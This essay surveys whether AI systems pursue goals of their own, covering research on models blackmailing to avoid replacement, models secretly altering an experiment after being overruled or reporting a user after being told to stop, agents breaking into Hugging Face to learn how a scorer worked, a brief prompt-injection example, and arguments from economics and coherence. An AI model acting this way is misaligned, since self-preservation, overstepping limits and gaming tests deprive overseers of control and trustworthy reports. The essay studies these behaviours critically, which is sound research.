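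If a goal is the system's own, it should also persist when instructions forbid it, and the results on this are mixed. VentureBeat reports that explicit orders not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. Ministral 8B's blackmail rate fell from 18% to 8% with a safety instruction, and rose to 68% with three added lines stating that all strategies were acceptable. Much of the behaviour therefore depends on what people write in the prompt. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* goes further by attributing the behaviour to ambiguous instructions, because strictly ranking the model's goals reduced harm more than warnings and threats did. This explanation fits Ministral 8B but not DeepSeek Chat, which blackmailed in 74% of runs with a safety instruction and 72% without one.

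Several critics thought the scenario strongly steered models toward blackmail. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the experiments, said his team had to keep adding details until models saw harm as their only option. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* describes how Nostalgebraist, one of the harshest critics, rebuilt the scenario to make it more realistic and give the model fewer legitimate worries about its replacement. Claude Opus 4 still very often misbehaved to preserve itself, which Nostalgebraist found more alarming than the original results.

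When the researchers asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it judged the situation real and 6.5% of those in which it judged it a test. The models may also have been role-playing, though one might expect the opposite pattern if Claude was playing the villain because it recognised a story.

### What later models did

By 2026 some developers had largely eliminated blackmail in this test, and others had not. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. In *From 8B to Frontier*, which covers 22 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in 0% or 1% of runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 95% and DeepSeek V3.2 in 94%. Evidently, a model can be capable without this kind of self-preservation.

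Anthropic had suspected that its own rewards were accidentally encouraging the behaviour. It now thinks that most of it came from the initial training on human writing, and that later training failed to discourage it. Nearly all of that later safety training was ordinary chat in which the model had no tools to use. If Anthropic is right, the model acquired the tendency without anyone assigning it. The tendency was also fairly easy to remove. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, but when the examples also included reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%. A small set of conversations in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas worked about as well.

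The low scores may overstate the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in its output. Louis Thomson found that the built-in scorer counts blackmail only if the model mentions its leverage directly in an email to the victim, so it can miss subtler pressure. Anthropic warns that training on prompts similar to the test can lower the score without improving behaviour elsewhere. It also warns that its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose some catastrophic action.

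Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, therefore looked for misconduct in new scenarios. In one, the model is the main research agent on an AI company's project to remove certain internal representations from another model. The agent has objected that this would take away the other model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project lead has overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment while presenting it as legitimate in 11 of 20 runs, and intervened openly in 8 more. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly once. The ten other models never intervened secretly in 200 runs, but most sometimes blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team.

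This looks a lot like refusing and resisting, which Fernandez Macias says a system with genuine agency would be able to do. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the script supplied both the objection and the history of having raised it. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it might be in a test, and Lynch and colleagues had searched for setups that would produce failures. The experiment shows that a model will sometimes act on a value against its operator's explicit decision, but it is harder to tell where the value came from.

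In another scenario, GPT-5.5 did harm by obeying its user in one run, but defied him in a different run. The user, a fictional startup founder, had paid himself $35,000 of the company's money. When GPT-5.5 obeyed, it helped him explain the gap to an investor and remove the payment from a spreadsheet. In the other run, he told it to stop taking actions, but it then reported him to the lawyer handling the company's closure and warned the investors.

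### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

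Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they reached their answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". In a shorter account of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The evidence for this is mostly the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual motives. To read that reasoning, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they described as often unreliable.

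The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio took the incident as a warning about the agents themselves. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that AI agents are willing to cheat and deceive in pursuit of misaligned and unintended goals, that controlled tests had shown this for months, and that a real case should serve as a wake-up call. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that attributing recklessness to the agent is a category error. She argued that an artifact has no purposes independent of the specification, incentives and testing regime its developers chose, so its deceptive behaviour is evidence about their safeguards. The obvious remedy is technical research on alignment if the agent is to blame, but testing obligations, incident reporting and liability if the company is.

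Dignum seems right about responsibility, but who is responsible doesn't settle whether the agents had goals. The law can hold a dog's owner liable for a bite even if the dog meant to bite. Likewise, OpenAI's agents still sought a passing score, even if OpenAI's choices fully explain why. The goals could also have resulted from those choices and still been unintended, as Bengio claims they were.

Some of the dispute is about vocabulary. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilisation with conspiracies and sacrifices. Olson argues that this language suggests motives before anyone has established them and draws attention away from OpenAI's failures. Patel replied that he saw no value in avoiding words like "intention" when the behaviour is hard to understand without them. His reply is close to Dennett's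 test for taking the intentional stance. The phrase "trying to learn how the scorer works" seems to pass that test, but "sacrifice" probably doesn't, because one can predict the same behaviour without supposing that the agents understood death.

The Social Europe article interprets the incident as obedience, because the agents worked for days on absurd tasks without questioning them. It argues that real agents would have refused, or tried to escape to be free. A few declined to join the attack, calling it unethical, but the article attributes this to statistical variation, because the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. But an agent need not want freedom, and one whose own goal was to pass tests would have stayed and tried to pass them, as these did.

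It's also unclear whether the agents were obeying. OpenAI had asked them to solve the tasks in a particular way, and an agent that cared only about doing so would have reported that it couldn't be done. These agents sought a passing score by whatever means they could find. One can describe this as pursuing an assigned goal by unapproved means. But training may instead have given them a goal of scoring well, which usually coincides with the assigned goal but didn't when the tasks were impossible. The Social Europe essay contains some evidence for this second description. Training had reinforced the coordinated rule-breaking, and the agents rebuilt it from scratch after OpenAI had cleaned the systems. The inclination to help other agents raises the same question, since some agents risked failing their own tasks for the group. According to the essay, OpenAI had trained the models to cooperate.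 This may well explain the inclination, but it doesn't mean that anyone assigned helping other agents as a goal for these tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect people to keep control of AI, changed some of their assumptions after this and similar incidents. According to a later article in The Indian Express, they accept that companies have been worse at basic controls than the two expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak ones. They still see no loss of human control, because the agents were trying to complete tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little evidence so far that agents have persistent goals of their own. The last point seems the strongest. A taste for passing tests might be a goal of the agents' own, but evidence for that would have to show them still pursuing scores after the task was withdrawn, or in work that nobody was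 scoring.

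## The economic case for building agents

Firms have reasons to let AI systems act for them whether or not those systems have goals of their own. A retailer that lets a program order its coats saves the time of whoever used to approve the orders, and it probably gets the coats into the shops sooner. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen built a general argument on this in 2016. Other writers have since added steps, and the whole now runs roughly as follows:

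1. Many valuable tasks require someone to act, and good advice is only part of the work.
2. Human approval is slow and costly.
3. Anyone with a good planning tool can easily turn it into an agent.
4. Organisations that delegate more to AI will outcompete those that delegate less.
5. So developers will build agents, and organisations will deploy them.

Gwern points out that people really want to be at their destination without having driven there, rather than to get good directions from Google Maps. But plenty of people who would like a chauffeur still drive themselves because a chauffeur costs too much. Similarly, whether a firm delegates to a system, letting it act without approving each action, depends on what approval costs and what mistakes cost.

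### What approval costs

Suppose a port closes and a system has to make 200 decisions about where to send coats. It spends five seconds on each, so it finishes in about 17 minutes. If a manager spends two minutes approving each decision, the same work takes almost seven hours, and 96% of that is the manager's time. In general, if the decisions come one after another:

T = N(a + fh)

- T is the total time.
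- N is the number of decisions, here 200.
- a is the AI's time per decision, here 5 seconds.
- h is the human time per approval, here 120 seconds.
- f is the fraction of decisions that a person approves.

| Decisions approved | AI takes 5 seconds each | AI takes half a second each |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 h 57 min | 6 h 42 min |
| One in twenty | 37 min | 22 min |
| None | 17 min | 2 min |

If the manager approves everything, an AI that works ten times faster saves only 15 minutes. This is an example of Amdahl's law: speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each trade, a better algorithm can at most double the firm's speed. A firm therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves.

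But the middle row of the table shows that a firm can keep a manager involved and still gain most of the speed. If the manager approves only one decision in twenty, the total time falls by 91%. How much control this preserves depends on which ten decisions the manager sees. A random sample will catch about one bad order in twenty before it goes out. The ten largest orders will include the most expensive single mistakes, but not a long run of small ones. If the system itself picks which decisions to refer, the manager is relying on it to detect when it might be wrong.

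The firm could also hire ten managers to work in parallel. That would make the wait much shorter, but the firm would still pay for a total of six hours and forty minutes of their time, and it wouldn't work if each decision depended on the one before.

Human approval is worth paying for when it prevents losses greater than its cost. If a manager's time costs £30 an hour and each approval takes two minutes, each approval costs £1. If the system gets 1% of orders wrong and the manager catches half of the errors, approval pays for itself only on orders where a mistake would cost more than £200. If the system makes a tenth as many errors, the threshold rises to £2,000. We should therefore expect firms to stop requiring approval for small decisions first, and to keep requiring it for large ones for a long time.

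Requiring human approval can also make results worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players may consult a chess program during the game. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the programs did most of the playing, and the humans won by choosing between their suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, players increasingly won because their human opponent made an error the program could exploit, sometimes just a misclick. But chess is an unusually favourable case for removing people, because everything relevant is on the board. In a business, a manager might know that a supplier is about to go bankrupt when the system lacks that information.

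The size of the bottleneck also depends on the kind of work. If an agent researches a question for an hour and then asks for a decision, a two-minute approval adds about 3% to the time. Longer tasks need fewer approvals, although a manager would presumably need more than two minutes to check an hour's work properly.

### Whether valuable tasks need a planner

A product can act without approval and still do no planning, but Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect developers to build planners anyway. The one he trusts most is that planning is a useful, general way to get a particular result in a complicated and unfamiliar environment, especially where trial and error is impractical. Running a business or a scientific experiment is largely work of that kind. He also thinks planners may be the most efficient systems to build with the available techniques. Many tasks come with little training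 data, so training one system that understands the world broadly and learns new tasks quickly may be easier than automating the tasks one by one. Finally, planning may develop in a sophisticated system even if nobody aimed for it.

Carlsmith counts all three as "incentives", which is a slightly broad use of the word. He compares the situation to a world in which the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood. People who only want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones, even if they would pay just as much for tables that don't burn.

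According to Gwern, YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a person would watch next with one trained by reinforcement learning, which accounts for how a recommendation affects what the person does afterwards. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years, and said the new system could lead users towards a different state instead of showing them familiar content. Whether or not this counts as planning, YouTube gained by optimising for the effects of its recommendations rather than for accurate prediction.

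Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at learns faster. Suppose a system has to find the temperature below which shoppers start buying coats, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs roughly a thousand examples if they are chosen at random, but only about ten if it can choose each one, because it can repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range and discard half. AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman level and led it to positions that never appeared in the human games.

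Gwern's argument supports agentic training better than agentic deployment. A system can choose its own training examples without permission to spend a retailer's money. Language models have also learned a great deal from text they had no part in choosing, which suggests that action is less necessary for intelligence than the argument implies. Gwern replies that most of that text records what people did and why, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate agents, which GPT-3 did surprisingly well.

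Carlsmith is wary of arguments that an AI must plan to do a task because people do it by planning. He thinks such claims have a poor track record. For example, the self-driving cars of 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it.

A firm might also get the benefits of a planner by combining systems that are not planners themselves. In Carlsmith's example, a company automates its chief executive's strategic work with four specialised systems. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and the last divides them into tasks. None of the four aims to raise the company's earnings, but the combined system plans towards that end. Splitting AI into separate services, as Drexler proposed, therefore does not automatically avoid agency.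 It does make it easier to keep people involved, since a real panel could do the judging. But if the other three systems finish in a minute and the panel meets only once a week, the company will be tempted to use the predicted judgement instead.

### Turning a planner into an agent

Once a good planning tool exists, turning it into an agent takes little more than an instruction. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, suggests telling the tool to keep coming up with actions that make a goal more likely, and to execute them. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool may recommend this itself. For example, a retailer might ask the tool how best to use its resources to handle port closures. Those resources include the tool, so the best plan may well be to let the tool place the orders. The tool could recommend this simply because it is good advice, without wanting anything.

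People may also build agents for reasons that have little to do with profit. *LLMs as a planning overhang* predicts that machine learning researchers will build them because they love making things, and AISafety.info suggests that some people will do it for the heck of it. But the commercial reason is probably enough. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, says that the labs are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. By 2026 few people disputed this, since the labs were already selling agents.

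Connecting a planner to an ordering system is easy, but making the combination reliable is much harder. A planner that is right 99% of the time is an excellent adviser. If it acts alone on 200 decisions, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right only 13% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure is 82%. Real agents can notice and correct some of their own mistakes, but one mistake can also cause others. For example, an agent that misreads the stock in one warehouse may misdirect every lorry that day.

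### Whether those who delegate more will win

The competitive premise is the weakest as a general claim, because it depends so much on the industry. It looks right in high-frequency trading, where a firm that waits for a person will lose the trade. But even there, the firm that delegates most doesn't always win. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, and the company merged with a rival the following year. Gwern finds the disaster unsurprising, because no profitable firm in that business could keep many people in the loop, and without them it is hard to work out what has gone wrong before losses mount.

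Militaries face similar pressure. Gwern reports that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and that the workload was slowly reducing the remaining oversight to a rubber stamp. People may delegate in this way just because they have too many decisions to review, without anyone deciding that they should give up control.

Liability weakens the economic case for agents. If a retailer's agent signs a bad contract, the retailer may have to honour it, and if the agent breaks into a supplier's computers, the retailer may end up in court. Carlsmith expects liability, regulation and public backlash to make risky systems less attractive to deploy. He also expects less responsible organisations to deploy them anyway, and others to feel they must follow or fall behind. Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters, such as somebody hacking an entire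 fleet of drones, might slow or even stop adoption in some settings, but thinks there will always be pressure to adopt agents.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue for stopping short of full delegation in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They divide AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls. The table illustrates these levels with the coat retailer.

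| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a supplier's email |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sends a complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Looks up the stock of one coat in Leeds |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Reorders coats until every shop has enough |
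| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own ordering software and uses it |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow with each level of autonomy. At the tool-call level, an inaccurate model picks the wrong tool. In a multi-step agent, the errors cascade, and a fully autonomous agent may produce results unrelated to what anyone wanted. Outsiders can also hijack an agent. A supplier's email might contain instructions to send back the retailer's confidential prices, and an agent that can read and answer email might comply. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that semi-autonomous systems, which leave some control with people, offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

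This argument is about what developers should do, so it doesn't directly contradict a prediction about what they will do. It affects the prediction only to the extent that firms pay for the damage their agents do. A retailer loses money if its agent leaks its own prices, but may not lose any if the agent leaks its customers' addresses. It is also unclear whether the argument applies to current products. Coding agents write and run new code, which is how the table describes the top level, but Mitchell and colleagues object specifically to systems that can do so beyond predefined constraints, so they might accept a coding agent confined to one folder on one computer.

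In The Japan Times in March 2025, the economist Daron Acemoglu presented delegation as a choice that the industry still had to make. Under "AI as adviser", systems give recommendations suited to each person's circumstances and people always make the decisions, while under "autonomous AI", agents take over on people's behalf. He thought the biggest unaddressed question was which of these the industry was trying to build. An adviser can compete commercially where the person knows something that the system doesn't, or where customers are paying for someone to take responsibility, as they are with a surgeon. It is at a disadvantage where decisions are frequent, minor and easy to reverse. A lot of office work is like that, so firms seem unlikely to settle on the adviser model unless rules or customers push them towards it.

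### How much goal-directedness firms want

Even if firms want agents, they may not want strongly goal-directed ones. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, grants that a system that can work out how to achieve an objective saves its user the trouble of strategising. But the argument that AI will try to take control relies on a system that takes every effective opportunity to advance its goal, and firms can get most of what they want from a much less goal-directed system.

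Grace's example is a series of thermostats. An ordinary one switches the heating on and off, and a better one also opens and closes the windows. A very advanced one keeps the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by any means that seem worthwhile, including upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. Few customers would pay more for a thermostat that goes this far. Grace uses the term "weak pseudo-agents" for systems that make some outcome much more likely without looking for novel ways to bring it about. One could build such a system from a huge number of rules like "if the body is in the hallway, move north", and it might tidy a house quite reliably without ever looking for ways to improve.

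Grace argues that if strongly goal-directed systems are as hard to control as people who worry about AI believe, buyers have a commercial reason to avoid them. Such systems would cause minor disappointments well before they caused disasters, because users can rarely specify exactly what they want. She notes that employers often prefer employees who predictably follow the rules to ones who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. The most profitable level of goal-directedness is therefore probably in the middle. She adds that this level is likely to be higher than is best for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the user.

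This argument seems to deserve more weight than it usually gets, because it turns the economic case against the conclusion people most often draw from it, but it has two weaknesses. Firms can only avoid side effects they can see, and a system that forges a signature to release more money may look like a very good purchase until someone checks the accounts. Competition can also push firms past the level of agency they would prefer. In a later interview, Grace herself imagined an AI system for running a company's marketing that everyone knows is a bit dodgy. Firms would prefer a system that wasn't, but those that refuse to use it can't compete.

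### How far firms had delegated by 2026

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people at organisations of all sizes in May and June 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves. These figures count organisations that have moved beyond pilots, but don't measure how much an agent may do before someone has to approve it, so they include firms whose agents need permission for every order as well as firms whose agents never need it.

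The share of respondents who attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI of any kind had not risen. It was about 37%, as in 2025, although 80% said that AI had made them personally more productive. This is some evidence against the idea that delegation already gives firms a decisive advantage, but it is fairly weak, because competition can force firms to adopt a technology without making any of them richer. If every retailer's agents cut the cost of getting a coat to the shop, the price of coats may fall.

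AI time is not free either, as the port example assumed. One in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. Michael Chui, who co-wrote the survey, explains that the price of each unit of text a model processes has fallen, but the amount organisations use has risen even faster.

About 6% of respondents said that AI had brought their organisation significant value and at least 5% of its operating profit. In most business functions, this group was more than three times as likely as the rest to be scaling agents. Its members were also more likely to have decided how and when a person must check a model's output, and much more likely to be working to prevent unauthorised or unintended actions. Tinkoff and colleagues had only 92 such respondents, who were describing their own success, and the survey can't show what caused it. Still, the firms that say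 they gain most from AI seem to delegate more than others while being more deliberate about where they keep a person involved, which fits the middle row of the approval table better than the bottom one.

### Published probabilities

In April 2021 Carlsmith estimated a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, plan, and understand power. He gave an 80% chance that, if so, there would be strong incentives to build them, which makes the chance of both 52%. Most of the remaining 20% reflects the possibility that planning and an understanding of power are less useful than they seem, and that specialised systems do most tasks instead.

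In an interview after the release of ChatGPT, Grace estimated a 50% chance that, in 2040, AI tools would let a government department run with a hundredth of its staff. If such tools exist, she put 70% on agentic AI controlling most AI tools or, in another wording of the question, most resources, and said that anything from 60% to 90% seemed reasonable. Her main reason was that agents are economically valuable and people are already trying to make them. Together, the two estimates imply about a 35% chance that such tools will exist and be mostly under agents' control. In the alternative she described, some very impressive agents exist, but most AI work still happens in tools that people use.

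The prediction to which Carlsmith gave 80% could come true without any AI system having a goal of its own. A product that plans a retailer's entire supply chain on the retailer's instructions, understands what it could do with more power, and stops when told to would satisfy it. He treats the danger in a separate premise, to which he gave 40%, that it will be much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have the tendency and still look worth deploying. The economic argument makes it likely that firms will delegate a great deal to AI, but we can infer little from it about what the systems will aim at beyond the tasks people give them.

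## The argument from coherence

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that capable systems will become goal-directed whatever customers want, because inconsistent choices waste resources. Yudkowsky later developed the argument. On this view, a sufficiently capable system will come to behave as if it were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome according to how much the system values it. A system's choices are coherent if they can be described this way.

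### A money pump

Suppose a firm's buying system has a crate of parkas and $100. It prefers parkas to raincoats, raincoats to fleeces, and fleeces to parkas, in each case strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. A trader who knows this can offer it fleeces for its parkas, then raincoats for the fleeces, then parkas for the raincoats, which leaves it with a crate of parkas and $97.

| Offer | The system gives | The system gets | Money left |
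|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parkas and $1 | Fleeces | $99 |
| 2 | Fleeces and $1 | Raincoats | $98 |
| 3 | Raincoats and $1 | Parkas | $97 |

The system preferred the result of every trade to what it had before, but it now has the same parkas and three dollars less. After 33 rounds it has one dollar left. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Such preferences can arise naturally. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone who can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes to a cup of coffee. To keep their sugar intake down, they prefer one lump to two, and two to three. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three to one.

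The trader's scheme works only if the system doesn't look ahead. If it knows that exactly three offers are coming, it can reason backwards from the last, which it would accept. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with parkas and $97, while refusing would leave it with fleeces and $99. It prefers the fleeces, so it stops after one trade, having paid a dollar for something it likes better than what it had.

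Gustafsson shows that a cleverer trader can still get money from the system. The trader first asks for a dollar to go away and leave the system with its parkas. If the system refuses, the trader will offer to swap the parkas for raincoats for free. If it refuses that too, the trader will offer to swap them for fleeces, also for free. The system can tell that it would accept the fleeces, because it prefers them to parkas. It would therefore take the raincoats, because it prefers them to fleeces. So if it refuses to pay, it will end up with raincoats and $100, and it would rather have parkas and $99. It pays the dollar, although it could have kept both the parkas and the dollar by refusing all three offers.

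### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences one can describe with a utility function. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities, and it has four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
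- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, provided that the other 70% is the same in both lotteries. The same holds for any other probability above zero.

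An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if one can give each outcome o a number u(o) such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

EU = Σ p(o) u(o)

Here p(o) is the probability of the outcome, and Σ adds up the results over all outcomes.

If a system's preferences don't form a cycle, we can find its utilities by offering it gambles. Suppose it prefers parkas to raincoats and raincoats to fleeces, and we assign parkas a utility of 1 and fleeces a utility of 0. If it is indifferent between a raincoat for certain and a 70% chance of a parka (with a fleece otherwise), raincoats have a utility of 0.7. It should then prefer a raincoat to a coin toss between a parka and a fleece, which has an expected utility of only 0.5. No utilities fit the system in the money pump, because the utility of parkas would have to be higher than itself.

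People often violate the independence condition. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m), and the second implies the opposite.

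The theorem gives conditions under which a utility function can describe an agent. It doesn't establish that any real system meets those conditions, or that a system that fails them will lose money. A system that meets them needn't calculate utilities, and it can have any goal. It could be coherent whether its goal was for every customer to be warm or for every shop to be empty.

### From sure losses to goals in the world

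To get from money pumps to an AI with goals, one needs several more claims. The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a system doesn't maximise expected utility, some series of offers would lead it to give up something it values for nothing.
2. Highly capable systems will avoid such losses.
3. So highly capable systems will behave as if maximising expected utility.
4. A system that behaves this way is goal-directed.
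5. Its goals will be about the outside world, such as how many coats reach the shops, and not only about its own behaviour.

Someone who accepts all of this has a reason to worry about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system whose goal is to get as many coats as possible into the shops can deliver more of them if it has more lorries and stays switched on.

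*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) lists three ways a system might come to avoid sure losses. The system might detect and correct its own inconsistency. Its developers might remove the inconsistency because they want a system that succeeds. Or consistent systems might outcompete inconsistent ones.

### Shah's objection

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that even a perfectly coherent system needn't be goal-directed in any worrying sense, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Imagine a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the robot's next action, and define:

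U(h, a) = 1 if the robot does in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot scores 1 at every step and would have scored less by doing anything else, so it maximises this function. But it isn't trying to bring anything about, and there is no reason to fear that it will acquire resources to help it twitch.

A similar explanation can apply to the money pump. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Perhaps it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three. Grace points out that people pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home without thinking the airline has exploited them.

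Whether the buying system is worse off depends on what counts as an outcome. If its utility can depend only on which coats and how much money it has at the end of the day, it is three dollars worse off. If its utility can depend on the whole history of the day, it may have maximized its utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions allow both definitions of an outcome. So concluding that a coherent system has goals about the outside world requires an extra assumption that only certain things count as outcomes.

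Bales agrees that if we know only that an AI will maximise expected utility, we can infer nothing about what it will do. He adds that to predict its behaviour, we would have to restrict the beliefs it might have as well as the utilities. For example, a system that burns its stock of coats could still be maximising expected sales if it is confident enough that burning them attracts customers.

### Grace's reply

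Shah showed that coherence doesn't make any behaviour impossible, a point that also appears in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* Grace accepts this but thinks people draw too much from it. Coherence might still make some behaviour much more likely. Even if an observer can find a utility function that fits what a system does, the system may not actually have those preferences.

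In her example, an assistant bot buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. An observer could suppose that the bot wanted this exact series of purchases, or that it just likes agreeing to things. But if the mechanism inside the bot really favours better memberships and lower bills, and weights them differently in different comparisons, then the bot is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

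Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there and talk. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they agree on where to go.

She also guesses that resolving such conflicts usually makes a system more goal-directed. If a system treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a value of about twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting to ride a dolphin, or to perform one particular series of twitches. Once it has settled, it stops undoing its own work, so it has more effect on the world. Similarly, a company that keeps changing chief executives makes little progress if each one reverses the last one's strategy.

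This reply seems right, but modest. Grace says nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years of it haven't made people coherent. She also acknowledges that it isn't obvious what counts as a preference inside a system, apart from the behaviour it produces. In the gym example, we supposed that the bot wanted to save money. If a system has nothing like preferences, the pressure may not apply to it.

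### Thornley's objection

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, disputes an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a system must either maximise expected utility or risk a sure loss. He argues that none of the theorems writers often cite as proof of this claim establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern losses. The "Dutch book" arguments involve bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It connects maximising expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, which are worse than some available alternative in one respect the agent cares about and better in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

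Thornley thinks completeness is the doubtful assumption. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might still be unable to choose if the egg came with a dollar. They aren't indifferent, because if they were, the dollar would decide it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one has no utility function.

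Such an agent might seem vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the buying system has a preferential gap between a contract with a foreign factory and one with a local factory. It starts with the foreign contract. The trader offers to swap it for the local contract, and then offers to swap it back for a one-dollar charge. The system has no preference against either trade, so it might make both and end up with the foreign contract and a dollar less.

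But it can avoid this by never choosing anything that it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the foreign contract, it refuses to take it back at a cost of a dollar and keeps the local one. It loses nothing by refusing, because it didn't prefer the foreign contract minus a dollar to the local contract.

Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, if the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A, so the agent must take C. This goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

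The objection doesn't affect the original money pump with three kinds of coats, which works on any agent whose preferences run in a circle. But an agent can avoid circular preferences and still lack a utility function. Gustafsson gives money pump arguments for the full versions of transitivity and independence, but Thornley notes that they assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with preferential gaps.

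### Replies to Thornley

Shah replied that Thornley defines a coherence theorem too narrowly, since every theorem has assumptions and a short English description will usually leave some out. He offered a small theorem of his own. Suppose an agent will name a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and never pays overall for a round trip. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, then it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. They eventually agreed on most of the substance. Shah thinks the claim that an AI will have preferences needs a separate argument, and that there are plausible ones that don't rely on coherence.

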